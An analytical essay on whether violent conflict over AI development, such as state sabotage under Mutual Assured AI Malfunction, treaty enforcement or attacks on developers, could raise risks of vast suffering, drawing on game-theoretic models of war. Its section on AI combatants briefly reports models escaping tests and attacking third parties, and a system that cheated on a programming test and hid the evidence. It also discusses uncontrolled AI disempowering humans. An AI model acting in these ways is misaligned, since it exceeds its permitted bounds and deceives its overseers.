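# Whether violent conflict over AI development could make outcomes of vast suffering more likely

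## The claim and the ideas behind it

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns extinction, because a superintelligence that humans cannot control might kill everyone. A smaller body of writing deals with suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of vast suffering, usually defined as far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. People in both debates have to consider the possibility that someone will use force over AI, whether a state that attacks a rival's projects or a group that attacks the people who build the systems. Some writers argue that the use of force could lead to vast suffering, which they consider worse than extinction.

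James Miller, an economist at Smith College who specialises in law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology, argues very briefly that violent conflict over AI development could make outcomes of vast suffering more likely. His post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* appeared on 22 September 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It gives seventeen reasons why violence by non-state actors would make extinction more likely, in reply to the idea that someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and who judges actions by their results, might rationally endorse such violence. Miller argues that states and corporations command far more force than any group of activists. Because AI development spans several continents and thousands of researchers, attacks would push talent and money to safer places without stopping the work. He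 also argues that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry, and that China's government would probably break off contact with any movement that had ties to violence, which might end the slim chance of an international agreement.

The claim about suffering comes in the closing paragraph, where Miller writes that even a rise in the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would be a catastrophic loss, and that violence might also raise the probability of outcomes worse than extinction. Miller explains how in only half a sentence, saying that actors would "leverage anticipated future capabilities to coerce present opponents". Someone who expects to control a superintelligence in a few years could threaten people today with what it will be able to do to them then.

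Miller does not explain who would make such threats, what they would threaten, or why they would go through with it, so his claim about suffering is a conjecture. None of the five comments on the post tested the claim or discussed the closing paragraph. One reader disputed the harm to AI safety's reputation, arguing that radical environmental groups have done little damage to mainstream climate activism. Another complained that people who favour violence were unlikely to come forward to correct him. Miller agreed, and wrote that he had asked two AI systems to look for mistakes but had left out the best case for the other side because he feared people would quote it out of context.

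Miller's post is about violence by non-state actors, but coercion based on expected future power suits states at least as well, since a government near the front of an AI race has better grounds than a small group for expecting overwhelming power later.

### Five premises

For the conjecture to hold, and to matter as much as Miller suggests, five things have to be true.

1. The race to build advanced AI gives some people, companies or states an occasion to use force.
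2. Force brings coercion. The parties try to get their way by threatening harm to their opponents, or to what their opponents care about, and some of them rest these threats on power that they expect to have later.
3. Some of the threats are threats to cause vast suffering, and some of those who make them carry them out.
4. The total chance of vast suffering rises as a result.
5. Small changes in the probability of extinction or of vast suffering matter greatly.

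Once somebody has used force, three more steps must follow for this sequence to end in vast suffering. A future power must coerce others, that coercion must lead to a threat to cause vast suffering, and somebody must carry out the threat. The probability that all three happen is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. If each step had an illustrative one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. The sequence can therefore be improbable even if every step is believable.

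Even if conflict opens a path to vast suffering, the total chance of such suffering might not rise. Conflict could also close other paths, for instance by delaying the systems capable of causing suffering on that scale. Miller predicts that violence by non-state actors would bring no such delay, because the work would move elsewhere and frightened leaders would speed it up. If he is right, there is one less reason to expect the total chance to fall, at least for this kind of violence. But this part of his post also consists of forecasts, most of which he hedges with "likely" or "probably", and a war between states might go quite differently.

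Unlike the other premises, the one about small changes concerns how to weigh outcomes rather than what will happen. Someone could accept all the others and still refuse to base a decision on a one-in-a-thousand chance. Anyone who rejects any of the five premises would still have to answer Miller's seventeen other reasons against violence.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, if a dam's collapse would kill all 5,000 people in the town below, a 1% chance of collapse means 0.01 × 5,000, or 50, expected deaths. If neglect raises the chance to 2%, the expected number is 100. The dam will most likely still hold, but the neglect adds 50 expected deaths. By this rule, an official with money either to repair the dam, which would bring the chance back to 1%, or to prevent 20 certain deaths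 elsewhere should repair the dam.

The same multiplication explains why some people give priority to s-risks while thinking them improbable. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works mainly on s-risks, Anthony DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He gives two general reasons for doubting that s-risks will happen at all: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The case for caring about them is that future sentient beings could vastly outnumber the people and animals now on Earth, especially if civilisation spreads into space, so even a small probability may mean a large amount of expected suffering.

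The dam is an easy case, though. Its outcomes can all be measured in deaths, whereas extinction and a future full of misery have no common unit, and people disagree about how many good lives, if any, could make up for one of torment. An engineer can also estimate the chance of collapse from the record of other dams, but there is no such record for s-risks. DiGiovanni discusses the resulting difficulty as cluelessness: people may be unable to tell whether an action raises or lowers the chance of a distant outcome, because that chance depends so heavily on things they cannot now know.

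His answer is to look for events in the nearer future that would lock in a lasting state of the world, because then we only have to predict what leads up to the lock-in. The arrival of the first AI that can both defeat its rivals and keep its own goals fixed could be such an event. This answer applies to Miller's conjecture if violence affects who builds that AI or how much hostility surrounds its development. If violence affects neither, predicting its effect on the far future is close to guesswork.

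### What counts as vast suffering

The idea that a future could be worse than none resembles a common judgment about some animals' lives. In a talk that appears as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel gives the example of chickens in battery cages, whose lives people commonly judge so bad that it would be better not to bring the birds into existence. He defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. The suffering must be both severe for each being and spread across a vast number of beings.

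The comparison with the past goes back to a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. *S-risk FAQ*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them as defining s-risks by suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) uses a slightly different threshold, requiring suffering to exceed its current amount by several orders of magnitude. He therefore excludes animal farming, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni's figures.

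DiGiovanni quotes another wording from Althaus and Gloor, "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and explains that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison is now with a forecast instead of past suffering, and the forecast includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

The choice of definition matters. Suppose a future civilisation has spread between the stars and commands ten billion times Earth's resources. It spends 99.99% of them on lives that nearly everyone would call good, and the other 0.01% on simulations of nature and very realistic games, in which some of the simulated creatures can suffer. That 0.01% is still a million times Earth's resources, so the suffering in those simulations and games could easily exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. By the first definition,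 this future is an s-risk that has come true, yet many people would readily choose it over extinction.

Under the second definition, whether the mostly happy civilisation counts as an s-risk depends on how much future suffering one expects. Suppose a similar civilisation has a 1% chance of turning out so badly that 10% of its resources go to suffering minds. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1% of resources, to expected future suffering. This is ten times the 0.01% that goes to suffering in the mostly happy civilisation, which therefore looks minor and might not qualify. A more optimistic forecaster, who expects hardly any suffering, would have to call the same future an s-risk. The definition picks out the outcomes that matter most to someone trying to reduce suffering, but two people with different forecasts can disagree about what the term covers.

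Miller avoids the term "s-risk" and writes of "worse-than-extinction outcomes involving vast suffering", which is narrower than a definition based on comparison with past suffering. If any large civilisation with a little suffering counted, almost everything that helps humanity survive and spread would raise the chance of an s-risk, and the argument would no longer be a specific objection to violence. His claim has to be about futures with so much suffering, or so little good, that it would be better if nobody existed in them. How many futures that covers depends on how one weighs misery against happiness.

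### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about, and DiGiovanni adopts the same division.

In an agential s-risk, some agent causes the suffering on purpose. The motive might be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge. Baumann adds that the sides in an escalating war might threaten the worst outcomes they can bring about to make the other side yield. Miller's conjecture depends on this kind of s-risk, and an example would be an AI carrying out such a threat against an enormous number of minds. The agent need not like suffering, and DiGiovanni thinks any given agent is unlikely to have suffering as a goal. He thinks that AIs with different goals might inflict harm as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants harm for its own sake. But he recognizes that such an outcome leaves every side worse off, so each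 has a reason to avoid it, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why bargaining would fail.

Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of some other aim. An AI might run large numbers of detailed simulations of minds to learn about human psychology or predict what its rivals will do, and if the simulated minds could feel, many of them might suffer. The AI would either be indifferent to this or find that avoiding it took too many resources. DiGiovanni notes that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all, and a large share of the scenarios depends on the answer. Conflict could also affect this kind of risk, since it may determine whether the winners care about such minds.

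A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. If life were common on other planets, the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals suffer on Earth might be happening on an astronomical scale. Baumann worries least about this kind, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the same hunger and disease would be an incidental s-risk, because human action would have caused them.

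He calls his examples informed guesses and thinks that together they may account for only a small part of the danger, with the rest being things nobody has yet imagined. The same caution applies to coercion by future power, because being easy to picture does not make it probable.

### Extinction with and without surviving AI

Human extinction could have very different consequences for future suffering depending on whether AI that can maintain itself already exists. If a pandemic killed every human before anyone had built such AI, power stations and computers would stop, and no agent from Earth would be left to threaten, punish or simulate anyone. Wild animals would go on suffering as they do now, and another intelligent species might eventually evolve, but humanity and its machines could no longer cause vast suffering.

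If AI systems kill the humans, or outlive them, and keep the power stations and data centres running, humanity is still extinct but powerful agents remain. DiGiovanni warns that AIs which permanently disempower humans may also cause s-risks. An uncontrolled AI would probably try to use any resources it could reach for its own goals. It might run many suffering computations while making its plans, and it might be especially willing to start conflicts with other agents. It would also have strong reasons to keep its goals from changing, so bad initial goals could last. However, an AI that cares nothing for people has little reason to keep them alive and in pain if it can do without them. The danger after such an extinction lies mostly with new minds the AI might create and rivals it might fight or threaten.

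Miller's readers fear extinction by AI, which would normally leave the AI in place. His two warnings, of a higher risk of extinction and of a higher risk of vast suffering, can then both come true in the same future. They are harder to reconcile if the violence grows into a war that destroys civilisation and its computers along with the human species, because no agent from Earth could then cause vast suffering later. If all extinction were of this kind, Miller's 98% chance of extinction would leave only 2% of futures in which such suffering could occur, and a 99% chance would leave only 1%. The suffering could therefore become more likely overall only if it occurred in a larger share of those fewer futures.

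## Who might use force over AI, and what has been proposed or done

Four kinds of force come up in the debate over AI. A government might sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects because it fears what the rival will build. Governments that have agreed to limit AI might attack someone who breaks the limit. Private individuals might attack the people who develop AI, or their offices and data centres. AI systems might also fight, either for the people who control them or for goals of their own.

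A missile that destroys a data centre does the same damage whether it is meant to hold back a rival or to enforce a treaty, but under a treaty the owners can know the rule beforehand and avoid the strike by following it. This matters for Miller's conjecture because people who can stay safe by following a known rule have less reason to respond with threats of their own.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

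Much of the argument about force between rival states concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack first because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarizes their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to keep rivals from racing towards it.

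A government that saw a rival close to completing a superintelligence would feel threatened whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that lost control might bring disaster on everyone, and one that kept control could use the superintelligence to dominate other states. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, quotes the proposal's conclusion that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects".

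To act in time, a government has to know that the project exists, roughly how far along it is, and that it amounts to a bid for dominance rather than another commercial product. The government then threatens the project itself. Possible measures range from covertly sabotaging a training run (the long computation that produces a model), through cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres and their power supplies.

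A government has little reason to bid for dominance through AI if its rivals are sure to sabotage the attempt. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on that threat, rather than on the threat to kill an attacker's population that underlies mutual assured destruction. Sabotaging a computer project would kill far fewer people than destroying cities, so the threat is easier to believe. If every government believes it, none makes the bid and none has to carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

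They also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would make clear in advance which steps they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a general attack. They would build large data centres far from cities to limit deaths from a strike. Inspections, partly carried out by AI, would let a state show that a project is harmless without giving away its secrets.

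How well the threat of sabotage deters a government from seeking dominance depends on how likely the sabotage is. The threat may fail to deter even if it is quite likely to work at every stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that dominance is worth 100 units to a government, and that a bid for it uses up 10 units and has a 50% chance of success if undisturbed. The bid is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40 units. Now suppose that rivals have a 90% chance of noticing the bid, a 90% chance of daring to attack if they notice it, and a 90% chance of stopping it if they attack. The chance of sabotage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The bid still succeeds about 13.5% of the time, so it is worth about 3.5 units, and a government that looked only at these sums would go ahead. With a 95% chance at each stage, sabotage becomes about 86% likely and the bid is worth about −3 units. These sums leave out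 the war that might follow a failed bid, which would make most governments more cautious.

There are reasons to doubt each stage. Satellites can see a large data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The decisive advance might also be a better method that needs no new building. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that the phases of a race may blur together if the arrival of very capable AI is neither a single event nor observable. A defender of MAIM can answer that governments also have spies, and that secrets are hard to keep in companies with thousands of employees. Spies help, but they often bring back partial information. A government would therefore risk hitting a harmless project if it attacked on weak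 evidence, or acting too late if it waited for strong evidence.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. MAIM is supposed to respond to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but companies regularly release better models, and each release could be a step towards dominance or simply a better product. A government might keep the threshold vague on purpose, hoping that its rival will stay well below it, but the rival may then cross it by accident or decide that an attack is coming whatever it does. A measurable threshold, such as AI research that runs with no human involvement, would be clearer, although companies would probably approach it gradually and disagree about when they had reached it.

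Even a successful attack may only delay the project. A government can rebuild a data centre, and its researchers will still have their knowledge. Unless the two sides use the time to reach an agreement, the attacker will have to strike again, probably against a better defended target. A supporter might reply that the threat has worked if it gets the rival to negotiate. If it does not, the result is what *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes as a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive action. Under MAIM, a state must refrain from a kind of research that it may already be doing, rather than from one unmistakable act as in nuclear deterrence.

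In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States, and that countries race because they expect whoever comes first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their proposal draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, such as submarines that could survive a surprise attack, which reduced the pressure to shoot first. Similarly, a country that can withstand an attack on its data centres, or a period in which its rival is ahead, has less reason to panic.

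The two strategies conflict because MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, while resilience makes them harder to sabotage. The choice between them depends largely on how long a lead in AI would last. If a state can catch up after falling a year or two behind, enduring the gap is much safer than bombing a nuclear power. If the leader could disarm everyone else within months, resilience might not be enough, and MAIM's supporters would have the better argument.

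### The CNAS report and the Chinese response

MAIM covers great powers in general, while CNAS's report, published on 27 August 2026, focuses on what the United States should do about China. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), generally defined as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

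CNAS makes nine recommendations. One is to hold an exercise in which officials work out at what point they would step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and how. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others are more peaceful, including diplomatic channels with China and a better way of tracking how close each country is to AGI. CNAS itself says the race could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways, and that policymakers will have to deal with both rivalry and a need for coordination.

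Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a "laggard state", the country that is behind in AI, could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he describes missiles and bombs as the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

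The headlines of both articles are more warlike than the recommendations. Both articles also say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS explicitly declines to judge whether or when it will arrive and only considers a hypothetical world in which it is imminent or already exists. Stokes does discuss military action, however. According to 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site, he discusses preventive strikes before China has AGI, and he told an online event that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He wants the United States to prepare for the option but does not urge it to attack.

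CNAS gives a reason for restraint, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If so, a strike would risk war between nuclear powers to prevent an advantage that might have been small. Someone could accept this and still favour an exercise in which officials rehearse the decision, because they may find out how bad the option is before a crisis, although Beijing would also learn of the rehearsal.

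Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat, and argued that the report makes open international cooperation on AI more urgent. It promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", without saying how. It thinks ideas from CNAS could become official policy because people move between the think tank and the government.

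The commentary on 华侨网 was a little more measured, acknowledging that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. But it argued that discussing such strikes openly increases hostility. It also cited a warning from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, that any strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries.

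These press commentaries are not statements of Chinese government policy, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an attack. But they suggest that while an American planner may see a deterrence plan as a last resort against a dangerous project, a Chinese reader may see it as a plan to keep China behind by force. A government that took the second view would have reason to hide or protect its data centres and to prepare threats in return, which would make MAIM less stable.

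### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has already struck data centres, though in a war that was not about AI. On 1 March 2026, its drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Some reports mention missiles, and Kahn (2026), the AI editor of the business magazine Fortune, wrote "drones or missiles". According to Amazon, as reported by Fortune (2026), two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it.

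The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and outages spread to banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

The evidence does not suggest that Iran wanted to slow AI development. Its wider barrage against the Gulf states was retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, as Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) explains. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was targeted for supporting the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026).

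AI may have been involved in that support. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. Even if Iran had Claude in mind, it would have been attacking a tool its enemy was already using, whereas MAIM is about stopping a system that does not exist yet.

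Other data centres came under attack in the same war. According to an article from Georgia Tech, Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. It also lists a missile strike on 11 March, apparently by American or Israeli forces, on a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. Sources told The Washington Times (2026) that a banking data centre hit early in the war was the main means of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Here too, the attackers' reason was the computers' role in the enemy's war effort.

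The Washington Times also mentions a reported threat by Iran's Revolutionary Guard to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. This comes closer to coercion, though not the kind Miller describes, because Iran was relying on weapons it already had rather than on future power. But the more a country depends on a few large data centres, the more an enemy can gain by threatening them, even an enemy with no interest in who wins the AI race.

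### Enforcing an agreed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants governments to ban its development by treaty and enforce the ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes a draft treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He acknowledges that this is an invocation of force, but says it differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it.

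Yudkowsky uses taxes as an example. Refusing to pay can eventually lead to men with guns, but anyone who pays can count on being left alone. People can't count on avoiding private violence in the same way, because nobody can list everyone who might commit it or learn their rules. Yudkowsky grants that a predictable law can still be unjust, but argues that even people under an unjust law are better off if they know how to avoid its penalties.

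He applies the same test to states. In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he complains that opponents have misquoted him as calling for people to bomb or even nuke data centres. He means that states should use conventional weapons as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. He argues that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the United States and China should tell it plainly that they will destroy the data centre unless it is shut down.

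The plain language is part of the proposal. Yudkowsky thinks many wars began because one side failed to foresee when the other would fight. He cites a view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings about Poland as a sign of softness, and he points to a similar misunderstanding before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. If everyone understands a threat, nobody should have to carry it out. MAIM relies on the same idea, but without a treaty that sets out what is allowed, a state would have to guess which of its projects its rivals will tolerate.

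North Korea might never have signed the treaty, and its government would then see the strike as an attack by stronger countries, no more lawful than any other. This objection does not quite refute Yudkowsky, who asks whether force is predictable, not whether its target has agreed to it. But it weakens the case for calling the rule "law", since the great powers would be imposing it on everyone else. A government that rejects the rule may also resist it even if it understands the consequences.

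The treaty would be harder to enforce against a great power. Police can arrest a tax evader because they are far stronger than he is, but no one is that much stronger than China or the United States, and a strike on either would carry the same danger of escalation as the strikes Stokes discusses. Yudkowsky answers that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still cooperated on much of the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither expected to gain from a nuclear war. A treaty on AI could work similarly if the American and Chinese governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind. There is little sign of this in the dispute over the CNAS report, which is about who will get AGI first.

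Retaliation is another worry. Yudkowsky estimates that North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs and doubts that it would use them over a data centre, since that would end badly for its leaders. He adds that the world should not let fear of a nuclear strike destroy an arrangement that protects all life on Earth. Someone who is nearly sure that an unmonitored data centre could end in extinction will easily accept that conclusion, but a reader who thinks this unlikely will be much less willing to risk a nuclear attack, and clearer rules will not settle that disagreement.

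### Private violence against developers

Yudkowsky rejects private violence over AI partly because it is unpredictable and frightening, but mostly because he thinks it could not work. In his view, a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, since a system built in one country could kill people in all the others. Stopping one executive, researcher or company changes very little, because others will buy the same chips and look for the same discoveries. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not prevent 5% of the deaths.

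He asks his critics to imagine a headline announcing his own arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and asks whether anyone who read it would conclude that superintelligence would now never be built. If not, he argues, believing that AI will kill everyone gives no reason to attack the company, however strongly someone believes it. He is answering people who claim that anyone with such beliefs must secretly favour violence.

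Miller reaches much the same conclusion, and also expects violence to spoil the chance of an international agreement. This weakens the case for using violence to give governments time to negotiate a treaty, since it would delay AI development only briefly and make a treaty less likely.

The commenter who reminded Miller of radical environmental groups doubted only that violence would hurt the movement's reputation. Yudkowsky claims the opposite about movements in general, citing statistics that nonviolent ones achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with functioning police. These figures need some caution, because movements that turn to violence may have faced worse odds from the start. But even if the commenter is right about reputation, the point about replacement still stands. A movement could keep the public's sympathy after an attack and be no closer to stopping AI. The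 other complaint, that people who favour violence would not argue for it in public, is a fair reason not to read much into their silence, but it is not an argument for violence.

The US Department of Homeland Security has flagged an emerging threat from anti-technology activists, according to a WIRED report relayed by AlterNet. WIRED drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the department, the FBI and others. The warning reflects officials' concerns and is not a count of attacks. The label "anti-technology" is also broad, and could cover people who object to a data centre's noise or to losing their jobs and have never thought about extinction.

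### AI systems as combatants

AI is already used in wars between people. TechRadar reports that the United States has used AI systems to help coordinate bombing and missile campaigns, and CNAS lists new military capabilities among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power. In these cases the AI acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal might later let it make more of the decisions, but the conflict would still be between humans.

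An AI that fought for itself would use force against people or other AI systems that stood in the way of its own goal. Two observations suggest that this could happen, though they fall well short of establishing it. TechRadar mentions that models from American companies have escaped from tests and attacked third parties. Yudkowsky describes a system that cheated on a programming test and then cleaned up the evidence. Systems can evidently do things their developers never wanted, including things that harm outsiders. But they can do so without wanting power or survival, since a system trained to score well may break a rule simply because that raises its score.

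CNAS treats a large-scale loss of control as another way AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Under MAIM, too, a government may attack a rival's project because it doubts that the rival can control what it is building. The victim of a cyberattack from abroad may be unable to tell whether it came from an AI that had escaped its developers or from one that was following orders. The victim would then have to choose between helping the rival regain control and retaliating.

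## Why a race can end in fighting that both sides would rather avoid

Miller's conjecture depends on someone using force, and a race does not guarantee that anyone will. A war over AI would wreck data centres and chip factories and probably kill many people, and both sides know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about all wars is why the two sides fight despite knowing the damage it will do. Both would have been better off agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the war eventually produced, because they would have avoided that damage.

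Fearon, a political scientist, asks why leaders who take all the losses of a war into account might still fight. He therefore sets aside two familiar explanations, that leaders may be irrational and that they may enjoy a war's gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks the second matters a great deal in practice. The lack of a world government to stop leaders leaves them free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose something so wasteful.

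### The bargain that war destroys

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as influence over how the world uses AI. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer damage worth 0.1 whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, to either side. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If A were stronger and had an 80% chance of winning, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide. Its width is the sum of the damage to both sides, so the more damage a war would do, the more room there is for a deal.

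Fearon thinks rational leaders can miss this range in two main ways, and he adds a third that he finds less convincing.

One reason is that each side has private information and a motive to bluff. Suppose A does not know whether B's losses from war would equal 0.1 or 0.4 of the prize's value. In the first case B will fight unless it gets at least 0.4 of the prize, and in the second it will settle for 0.1. If A offers 0.4, B will accept in either case and A will keep 0.6. If A offers 0.1, A will end up with 0.9 if B accepts and 0.4 if B fights. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, the lower offer is worth 0.65 on average, so A does better by making it and accepting an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would announce the same thing if it dreaded war.

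AI gives governments more ways to misjudge who would win a conflict, so both sides could expect to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

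Private information probably explains the start of a war better than its length. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell cites figures showing that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and a tenth last more than 25. By then the two sides know each other's strength quite well, but they keep fighting. Powell therefore looks to commitment problems for the cause, though he calls this a research bet based on limited evidence.

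A commitment problem arises when a bargain would suit both sides but one would have reason to break it later. No court can make a great power keep an agreement, so the other side has to consider what its rival will want to do once circumstances have changed.

Fearon's third reason is that some stakes cannot be divided. He mentions past disputes over which prince should take the Spanish throne, but he doubts that such cases explain much, since states can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. A coin toss would give each prince an even chance of the throne, but it would prevent a war only if the loser accepted the result. Dominance through superintelligence may look indivisible too, because only one state can have it. The states could still agree to share the benefits if the state without superintelligence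 could trust the other to keep sharing them.

### A breakthrough that will change the odds

Now suppose that A is close to a breakthrough in AI. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today (p0) and will be 0.95 after the breakthrough (p1). War would do damage worth cA to A and cB to B, again as shares of the prize. B can fight now, while the odds are even, or wait and bargain with a much stronger A.

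Fighting now is worth 1 − p0 − cB to B. After the breakthrough A could get p1 − cA by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with less. The most that B can count on later is the rest of the prize, 1 − p1 + cA. B will therefore prefer war now to the best promise that A could be trusted to keep if

1 − p0 − cB > 1 − p1 + cA,

which is the same as

p1 − p0 > cA + cB.

If each side would lose 0.1 by going to war, the shift of 0.45 is larger than their combined loss of 0.2, and no bargain will hold. B would get 0.4 by fighting now and at most 0.15 by waiting. A would promise B a future share of 0.45 to avoid war, and both would gain from that deal. But B knows that A could later get 0.85 by fighting and would be unlikely to settle for the 0.55 the deal leaves it.

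If war does 0.3 of damage to each side, the total is 0.6 and a bargain is possible. B would now get only 0.2 by fighting, and A could credibly promise to leave B as much as 0.35. Peace is still not certain, because a stronger A might demand more than B could accept.

A's growing strength causes the war only because A cannot make a binding promise to B. If A could guarantee B its 0.45, the same breakthrough would give B no reason to attack. Fearon therefore attributes preventive war to a commitment problem rather than to the shift in power itself.

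These sums assume a single prize that the two sides divide once. In Powell's more general version, they have something new to divide in every period, so the rising side can also give its rival some of what it has today. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting. Powell admits that this seems to require a very large shift, and that a side falling behind can often make up some of the loss by spending more on arms. But the people who most want to race for superintelligence expect it to bring a sudden and enormous shift in power.

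### What nuclear weapons change

A nuclear war could easily do both sides more harm than the prize they were fighting over is worth. The chance of winning can shift by at most 100 percentage points, so some bargain is always possible if the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the full value of the prize. This is a strong reason to expect restraint from the United States and China.

But B's cost in the inequality is the cost of fighting now, while A's is the cost of fighting after the breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. A later war would then do A much less harm. If B's cost now is 0.3 but A's later cost is only 0.05, the total falls to 0.35, which is less than the shift of 0.45, so the bargain fails again.

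Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a later war would still do A great harm. But B has to decide before anyone knows whether he is right, and a government that fears losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, could be quick to attack in a crisis.

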